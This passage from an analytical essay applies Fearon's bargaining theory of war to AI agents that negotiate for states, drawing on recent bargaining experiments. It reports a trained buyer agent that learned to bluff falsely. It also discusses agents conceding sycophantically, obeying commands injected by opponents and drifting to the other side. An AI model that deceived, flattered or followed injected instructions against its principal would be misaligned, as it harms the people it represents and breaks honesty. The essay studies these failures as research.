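The trained buyer still closed fewer deals than GPT-5.4 did when the seller was GPT-5.4 or was begging, though it closed more with the two hostile sellers. The missed deals may reflect a rational gamble, since with GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer's average score was more than twice GPT-5.4's even with every failure counted as zero. A's rational demand of 0.9 in the private information example is the same kind of gamble. This kind of training may therefore make agents fit the theory better without making them reach agreement more often.

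The buyer also learned to bluff. It told the cologne seller "I can go no higher" at $30, with $26 of its budget left. The reward depended on the price, so it did not discourage false statements. Bluffing helped the buyer here, but an agent that bluffs by habit could harm a state that later needs others to believe its warnings.

Training two agents to be tough also risks making them fail to cooperate with each other. The model that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained closed fewer deals when it played both sides, and Kimi learned in training to reject cooperation with its copies. These cases show that rewards can create habits that are harmful in some settings, but not how often this happens or whether the habits survive in commercial models, which developers train on many tasks at once.

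### Agents that know more but do not gain

In the bargaining theory of war, better information should help the side that has it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* tested this by having two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. They had to settle ten terms, including the price, model, colour and warranty, and each agent had its own random priorities. In some trials, the researchers gave one or both agents a ranked list of what the other side wanted. They scored each agreement from 0, the point at which an agent should walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

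| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller information helped the buyer. The agents' written reasoning shows that they understood the lists, but sellers mostly used them to offer what the buyer wanted and did not ask for enough in return. A seller that accepted the buyer's choice of model or interior got almost the same price as one that got its own choice. The buyer's gain is well outside the margin of error, but the seller's loss and the rise in failed deals are less certain because each row covers only 100 trials.

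The researchers then made both agents write down, before every offer, what they would give up and what they wanted for it. Agreements between informed agents came no closer to the most efficient possible, and the share of talks without a deal rose from 13 to 20 percent. That rise could be chance, because the same set-up without lists or written trades failed in 13 percent of trials in one experiment and 5 percent in the other.

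Almost any contract would have left both agents better off than none, so the talks that ended without one were bargaining failures. The share of talks that failed stayed about the same when both sides knew each other's priorities, although Fearon's account of private information suggests it should have fallen. The main model dates from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Each model bargained over a price in 1,800 negotiations with a simulated counterpart that followed known rules. A language model put the counterpart's decisions into words but could not change them. The researchers could therefore trace weak results to the tested model rather than to an unpredictable opponent.

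The older GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in only 52 percent of the negotiations where one was possible, while the other 12 models did so in at least 93 percent. When no deal could benefit both sides, 12 of the 13 models never made one, and the other made one in 0.17 percent of cases. As in the supply-chain study, current models rarely accept terms plainly worse than no deal, at least when the limit is a single number in the prompt.

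The models still responded to the counterpart's messages in a way that a rational agent would not. Two versions of the counterpart revealed through their tone whether they were conciliatory or aggressive, while two matching versions revealed little. Every model kept less of the gain when it received the informative messages, although the information should have helped. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Zhang and colleagues report that warm messages led agents to concede too much.

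This loss is close to a measure of exploitability, and it did not shrink as models improved. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall result of the 13 models but tied for the largest loss. The loss did shrink for all 11 models retested with real Amazon products and price histories. An independent reference price apparently gives an agent something to rely on besides its opponent's tone.

The researchers also gave some agents the exact probabilities of the counterpart's limit, urgency and attitude, calculated from its behaviour so far. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1 percent of the gap between its result and the best possible one. Telling it the true values closed the whole gap. A strong model can therefore use facts about its opponent much better than it can use probabilities. In disputes between states, A usually has only probabilities. To choose between a safe demand of 0.7 and a risky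 one of 0.9, A's agent must weigh a three-in-four chance correctly.

### What competition rewards

Even if better agents become available, principals have to notice that they need one. In Anthropic's office market, people with the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. A state may find it even harder to judge its agent, because it makes few treaties and never learns what a different negotiator would have got. Developers also sell the same models for writing, coding and conversation, so a model can succeed commercially while it bargains badly. This argument counts against the third premise, but it does not measure how the market works.

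Competition also rewards an agent for beating weaker ones. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The agents divided items, bargained over treaties or allocated a public budget. The researchers ranked the models by LMArena score, which is based on people's votes between chatbot answers. More capable models increased the total gain but took more from weaker opponents. The gap in ability among current leading models was already large enough to turn play from fair to exploitative. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help it. Treaty bargaining was less affected by unequal ability than the other two games, which is mildly reassuring for disputes between states.

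The supply-chain study found the same advantage within one family of models. GPT-5.2 earned an average profit of $931 selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2. Qwen3-Max's weak results as a seller show that upgrading is a less reliable remedy when the models come from different companies.

If only some states upgrade, wars may become more common before they become rarer. In the earlier example, B can't tell soft agents, which accept 0.42, from firm ones, which refuse anything below 0.5. B does best to offer 0.42 until about 29 percent of agents are firm. Every firm agent refuses that offer, so wars become more common as the share of firm agents rises toward 29 percent.

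| Share of firm agents | B's offer | Disputes that end in war |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.42 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.42 | 10% |
| 25% | 0.42 | 25% |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0% |

Above that level, B makes the safe offer, and the remaining soft agents benefit as well. The rise in wars depends on B not knowing whether a state has upgraded, so a state that could prove it had would get the safe offer at once.

### Letting a formula make the offers

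A principal can guard against these failures with current models. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* describes a system for freight brokers, who hire trucking companies to move other firms' goods. A fixed formula sets every offer, and the language model only puts it into words. Because the model doesn't control the price, a trucker can't change it with flattery, complaints or hidden commands.

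The broker starts from a minimum rate and moves towards a target. After a fraction t of the rounds, it has conceded t^(1/β) of the distance between them, where β is 3 divided by that distance as a percentage of the minimum. If the minimum is $1,800 and the target is $1,836, 2 percent higher, β is 1.5 and the broker has conceded 63 percent of the distance by the halfway point. If the target is $1,980, 10 percent higher, β is 0.3 and it has conceded only 10 percent. The broker thus concedes faster when it has less to gain by holding out. If market prices change the target during the talks, the broker applies the formula from its last offer and never lowers that offer, because truckers would see a withdrawn offer as bad faith.

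Across 115,125 simulated negotiations, the freight formula reached about as many agreements and saved about as much money as a language model that set its own prices. That model had only 20 billion parameters, so the comparison does not show that a formula can match the best agents. Results from TERMS-Bench suggest that simple formulas can't. The best of its three fixed rules kept 39 percent of the available gain, more than GPT-4o-mini but less than any of the other 12 models, which kept 52 to 69 percent. Those rules were cruder than the freight formula because they did not adjust to the size of the possible gain.

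A formula like this loses much of what makes negotiation useful. The freight system bargains over price alone, so it couldn't detect that A cares more about a harbour and B more about a mine. The formula is also predictable, so a trucker who worked it out could refuse every offer until the last round, when the broker pays the full target.

Like blocking all of B's messages, using the formula prevents A's offers from responding directly to evidence. If B mobilised its army, A's offer would change only if someone at home entered a new target. The freight system takes its targets from a separate pricing model, and a state could take them from its analysts. If those analysts relied on a sycophantic AI adviser, every offer the formula produced would reflect the adviser's errors.

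## Whether these failures break the theory differently from human biases

Human leaders have misjudged wars, and the bargaining theory of war has survived their mistakes. Scholars can often account for a human bias by changing one number in Fearon's model. If the same method works for AI agents that are prompt-sensitive, sycophantic or prone to drift, those agents pose no new problem for the theory.

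### The case for a difference

Overconfidence is one of the biases scholars most often blame for wars. The political scientist Dominic Johnson devoted his 2004 book *Overconfidence and War* to it. In Fearon's model, it changes each side's estimate of p, the probability that A wins. If both sides overrate their own chances by 0.05, A's floor rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and B's limit falls from 0.7 to 0.65, so the bargaining range shrinks by half. Higher costs of war still widen the range, and a shift in power still moves it without changing its width, as the theory predicts.

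Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, changes how A values each outcome. Suppose A now holds 0.6 of the territory and its leaders feel losses twice as strongly as gains. After subtracting the costs of war, A would end with 0.9 if it won and −0.1 if it lost. Relative to its current share, A has a 60 percent chance of gaining 0.3 and a 40 percent chance of losing 0.7, which would feel like losing 1.4. With losses counted double, the average is −0.38. Giving up 0.19 of the territory would feel equally bad, so A's floor falls from 0.5 to 0.41. In this example the bias makes A readier to settle, because A could lose everything it holds in a war.

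An analyst who has measured these human biases can apply the same correction to every dispute. Arguably, nobody can do this for the failures of AI agents. A prompt-sensitive agent's limit depends on how the treaty is worded, and an agent prone to drift may switch sides during the talks. The counterpart can deliberately trigger some of these failures, and states that use copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. If no fixed correction to the odds, the costs or A's preferences can describe such an agent, its failures would damage the theory more than human biases do.

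### People are less stable than the argument assumes

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option.

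Wording can change a human leader's reservation value in a similar way. In the example of loss aversion, A's leaders judged every outcome against the 0.6 they already held. Suppose a speech convinces them that the whole territory is rightfully theirs. Every outcome of fighting or settling now counts as a loss, so doubling the losses no longer favours either choice. A's floor rises by 0.09, back to 0.5, although the land, the odds and the costs haven't changed. In the earlier example of a prompt-sensitive agent, errors of about that size, 0.1 in either direction, caused war in a quarter of disputes. A's floor could rise further, because the calculation leaves out the willingness to gamble that Tversky and Kahneman found in people facing a certain loss.

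Opponents can exploit human reactions to wording too. In July 1870 Otto von Bismarck shortened a telegram about a conversation between the Prussian king and the French ambassador so that it read like a snub, and gave it to the press. He chose the wording for its effect on the French, and France declared war within a week. The telegram was not the only cause, because many people in Paris already wanted war.

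States also change character. When Empress Elizabeth of Russia died in January 1762, her country was winning a war against Prussia. Her successor, Peter III, admired the Prussian king. He made peace within months and returned the territory Russian troops had taken. Russia's Austrian allies must have found this about as strange as we find a buyer's agent that starts talking like the seller.

People are also sensitive to wording, open to manipulation and liable to change sides, so the remaining differences are practical. Bismarck had one chance to provoke the French government, whereas an opponent with access to A's model can try a thousand drafts on a copy before sending one. Everyone knew that Russia had a new ruler, but A and B may both fail to notice that A's agent has stopped playing its role.

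### Trained tendencies that a fixed correction can handle

Some failures of AI agents are as stable as human overconfidence. Qwen3-Max consistently gave up too much as a seller in the supply-chain experiment, and a principal who knew this could tell it to ask for more. Quirks are also stable by definition. A prompt-sensitive agent is consistently susceptible to wording, but the direction of its error depends on how the prompt is worded.

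Training could also give agents stable preferences that make war more likely. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that developers who select agents for beating their rivals may end up with spiteful agents, since an agent can improve its relative score by harming others. The post is part of a series about conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with abilities at least as broad as a person's. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) introduces the series.

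Suppose A's agent treats every unit that B gets as a loss of a quarter of a unit to itself. A peaceful split is then worth x − 0.25(1 − x) to the agent and war is worth 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.425, so its floor rises from 0.5 to 0.54. This narrows the range, but Fearon's model needs only a different utility function. Models can also pick up stable human errors from their training data. Hammond and colleagues mention the belief that one side's gain is always the other's loss and the habit of judging fairness in one's own favour, both known to obstruct human negotiations.

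### Describing the other failures in the theory's terms

Bargaining theorists already describe an opponent with an unpredictable limit by assigning it a "type", a hidden characteristic that it knows and others can only estimate. The calculation of how often a prompt-sensitive agent causes war used this method, with the error d in place of a hidden cost of war. B still faces a dilemma over how much to offer.

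The theory loses the assumption that A's type stays the same, and without that assumption B can't learn from experience. Suppose A's limit, the lowest offer it will accept, could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and A and B have three separate disputes with the same odds and costs. B makes the offer that is best for it in each dispute, without looking ahead. It first offers 0.5, which A accepts half the time. If A's limit is fixed, B can safely offer 0.5 again after an acceptance. After a refusal, B knows that the limit is above 0.5 and offers 0.6 next time. But if each new draft gives A's agent a new limit, B learns nothing about the next dispute from either answer.

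| Dispute | Chance of war if A's limit is fixed | Chance of war if each draft changes it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 25% | 50% |
| Third | 12.5% | 50% |

B could not tell from a single dispute which kind of opponent it faces. Over a longer relationship, the theory would predict that wars become rarer as the two sides get to know each other. That prediction would be wrong for the prompt-sensitive agent, and also for a human leader whose limit depended heavily on how advisers framed each crisis. Both columns are extremes, since an agent's errors under different drafts are probably related, and B could learn if the same draft were reused.

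Drift resembles a commitment problem because B can't rely on A's promise in either case, but the two give B different reasons to fight. In the earlier example of a commitment problem, a treaty that gave B 0.4 every year was worth 4.0 to B, and fighting at once was worth 3.9. B attacked anyway because A was about to become stronger. Suppose instead that the balance of power never changes, but from next year on A's agent has a 5 percent chance each year of drifting and breaking the treaty. If B can respond immediately by fighting at the same odds as before, the treaty is still worth about 3.97, so B has no reason to attack first. If B would lose a year's share before it could respond, the treaty is worth only about 3.85, so B does better to attack now.

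B can therefore protect itself against drift by monitoring A's agent and reacting quickly. These measures don't solve the problem of a rising power, where B's chances in a later war are worse however quickly it reacts. A scholar who classified drift as an ordinary commitment problem would correctly expect broken treaties, but might expect too many preventive wars and recommend the wrong remedy.

Shared errors among copies are easier to describe, because the theory can treat them as a shock that hits many states at once.

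### A security dilemma with four models

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides some evidence that changes in the strategic situation affect AI agents' failures predictably, which suggests that the failures follow a pattern the theory could describe. In the study, copies of four models played a security dilemma, in which each side might attack because it fears that the other will.

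In each period, both agents chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes for each agent without giving them numbers. From best to worst, they were attacking while the other did nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked. Every game lasted at most ten periods, but in the basic version the agents knew only that the number of periods was unknown.

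Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time. He added a third agent, told the agents there would be exactly ten periods, or let them send public messages. Each model played 20 games in each version, for a total of 320. The table shows the share of games in which someone attacked.

| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
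| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

A third agent and a known end to the game made war more likely for every model. Messages made war less likely for every model except Sonnet, which already had no wars. Yet in the basic game, one model went to war almost every time and another never did.

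Game theory can predict the direction of these changes without predicting the levels. When the end is unknown, two rational agents may both attack because each expects the other to, or both hold back because they expect peace to last and value it enough. GPT-5 and Sonnet could therefore both have been playing rationally with different expectations. A known end rules out most of this variation. Attacking is the better choice in the last period because there is no future peace to protect. Both agents can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in the ninth period either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. Three quarters of the games with a known end went to war in the first period, and some agents stated this reasoning explicitly.

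A third agent also pushes every model toward attacking. Suppose a model holds back only if it thinks the risk of being attacked is low enough. If it puts the chance that any one opponent will attack at 10 percent, a second opponent raises the risk to 19 percent. A model that tolerates a risk of 15 percent would then switch to attacking. A more trusting or more fearful model would not change its choice, but no model has a reason to become more peaceful. Part of the increase in war comes from having more agents who might attack. If each GPT-5 Mini copy attacks half the time, two copies produce war in 75 percent of games and three in 87.5 percent. The larger number of agents can't by itself explain why Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic game, sometimes did in groups of three.

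Both copies attacked in 27 of the 52 wars in the basic game, and only one attacked in the other 25. If the copies had chosen independently, there would have been about 26 of each, given each model's overall rate of war. The copies shared a tendency to attack, but beyond that, one copy's choice in a given game apparently did little to predict the other's.

The effect of messages is harder to interpret. Chupilkin argues that they reduced war by letting agents build trust and propose rules, such as announcing an attack one round in advance. But almost all the difference arose in the first period, before agents could read each other's messages. Without messages, 51 of the 80 games went to war in that period, compared with 33 with messages, and only one war began later in each version. The agents may have reasonably expected that talking would make peace easier to keep. Or the mention of public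 messages in the prompt may have made the game seem more cooperative, which would be prompt sensitivity.

The experiment can't settle this because it did not vary the wording. Chupilkin argues that nobody should expect the same results under every phrasing, since there is no defined population of prompts to sample from, and a small change in wording may alter the game itself. That is a fair defence of an experiment about the number of players or the length of a game. But an agent that bargains for a state has to read whatever draft it receives, so its principal needs to know how much the agent's choices depend on phrasing.

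This game does not test bargaining over a divisible prize, because the agents had no territory to divide and no way to make an offer. That left them with no reservation values and no bargaining range. The payoffs had no sizes, which makes it impossible to calculate the losses from a war. In Fearon's basic model, both sides do better under some peaceful deal than by fighting, but in this game each side's best outcome is a successful surprise attack. The closest match is therefore his commitment problem with an advantage to striking first. Chupilkin did not run the game with people, and he warns against applying the results to real states.

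### What disclosure and binding promises can cure

The theory's explanations of war also suggest how to prevent it. If sides fight because they have secrets, they could agree once they proved the facts to each other. If they fight because promises are unreliable, a binding promise would help. Clifton argues that AGIs might be much better than people at both proving facts and making binding promises. For example, A might be able to prove its strength only by showing B a secret weapon that B could then learn to counter. To avoid this, each side could send a copy of its agent to inspect the other's, and the copies would report back only what was needed to reach a bargain.

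Disclosure would affect an agent with quirks differently. If B can inspect A's prompt-sensitive agent, B no longer has to guess the agent's limit, but it also learns which wording lowers that limit. In the earlier example, this knowledge ended the wars and made half of the treaties bad for A. The visiting copies would also share the weaknesses of the agents that sent them, so B could try flattery, lies or injected commands on A's inspector.

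Binding promises work better against sycophancy. If A publicly binds itself never to ratify a treaty that gives it less than 0.5, B gains nothing by pressing A's sycophantic agent to sign at 0.42. But if A binds itself to accept no less than 0.62 while B binds itself to concede no more than 0.58, they will fight, even though any deal between 0.5 and 0.7 would have been better for both than fighting. Clifton calls this miscoordination and considers it a further cause of war between rational agents, one that better technology for making promises could make worse.

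An automated promise is also hard to correct. Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet Perimeter system, designed to guarantee nuclear retaliation if an attack had incapacitated the country's leaders. Its threat was credible partly because people would have had little chance to stop the system. If A used an AI agent to make its threats credible this way, A would also have little chance to stop the agent if a misleading message triggered it.

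The table below compares the four failures. Its entries on outcomes and cures are based mainly on the worked examples, because most of the experiments did not measure outcomes or cures.

| Failure | Assumption it breaks | Likely result | Can the counterpart trigger it? | Would disclosure or a binding promise cure it? | Nearest human bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sensitivity | Preferences do not depend on how someone describes the dispute | Breakdown if B does not know the agent's limit, bad agreement if B does | Yes, by choosing the wording | No. A does not know the error, and B could exploit it | Framing effects |
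| Sycophantic concession | The negotiator wants what its principal wants | Bad agreement, or breakdown if the agent endorses its own government's optimism | Yes, by objecting or complaining | A binding minimum for ratification prevents bad agreements but not overoptimism | Politeness, or telling a leader what they want to hear |
| Persona instability | The bargainer stays the same actor | Bad agreement or a broken promise | Possibly, by prolonging the talks | Only a promise that the agent has no power to break | A delegate who comes to favour the other side |
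| Exploitability | Only informative signals change beliefs | Bad agreement, or breakdown if a bluff fails or a third party misleads the agent | Yes, by lying or injecting commands | Disclosure helps if the agent can tell real evidence from forgeries | Credulity |

Every failure in the table has a human counterpart, though the resemblance is sometimes loose. Sycophancy towards one's own government closely resembles the human habit of telling leaders what they want to hear, while obeying a command hidden in an opponent's letter is only a little like human credulity.

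### How well the theory fits AI agents

Researchers in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems could help people and machines cooperate, have given reasons to think the theory will fit AI agents better than it fits people. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that cooperation between machines may follow the principles of rational decision-making more closely than human cooperation does. Hammond and colleagues add that reliable AI systems could avoid some of the misjudgements that worsen human conflicts, because they can take in more information, compare more outcomes and state their uncertainty accurately. They also argue that bargaining under uncertainty fails because of incentives rather than a lack of ability, so the reasons Fearon gives for fighting could still apply to more capable agents.

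*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the theory to a possible war between humanity and AGI. It argues that information failures and commitment problems would be especially likely, partly because people can't easily measure what an AI system can do. That case differs from an agent bargaining for a state because the AI would be a party to the war, with its own aims.

The games with a known end support the view that models fit the theory better than people do. All 80 ended in war, as the theory predicts, whereas people in similar laboratory games often cooperate until near the end. Closer agreement with the theory meant more fighting in these games, so a government should not necessarily want an agent that fits the theory well.

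There are also reasons to expect the theory to fit AI agents worse than it fits humans. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) accepts private information and unreliable promises as the most plausible reasons for rational agents to fight, but warns that advanced AI systems may not behave like rational agents at all. Some may follow a mix of rules of thumb that is hard to describe with a utility function. Dafoe and colleagues mention both that machines may come closer to rationality and that they may cooperate well only with partners that use a narrow range of strategies. Similarly, Hammond and colleagues note that an agent trained against too few kinds of opponent could be badly overconfident when it negotiates with a new one in a high-stakes dispute.

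Both 2020 works predate today's language-model agents, and neither passage concerns flattery or prompt wording, so the best evidence for a worse fit is more recent. In the car sale, knowing the buyer's priorities did not help the seller, and every model in TERMS-Bench did worse when the counterpart's messages conveyed its attitude.

None of these papers argues outright that the answer depends on which prediction is tested, although Dafoe and colleagues come close by listing reasons on both sides. The experiments support this view. Models responded as predicted to a known end and a third player, but they responded only weakly to differences in patience and failed to profit from information. People also depart from the theory, but in different places. For example, they cooperate in games that they know will end. Scholars predicting what AI negotiators will do therefore need to check each prediction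 separately rather than assume that the models are more or less rational than people.

The check may also need repeating for each new model. A historian can use the overconfidence of leaders in 1914 to think about leaders today, because human psychology has changed little since. But developers replace their models every few months, and each new version may have different biases. Even among models available at the same time, results from GPT-5 would have been a poor guide to Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic game. If an analyst corrected for a particular agent's bias, as the theory's defenders propose, the correction could be out of date by the next round of talks.
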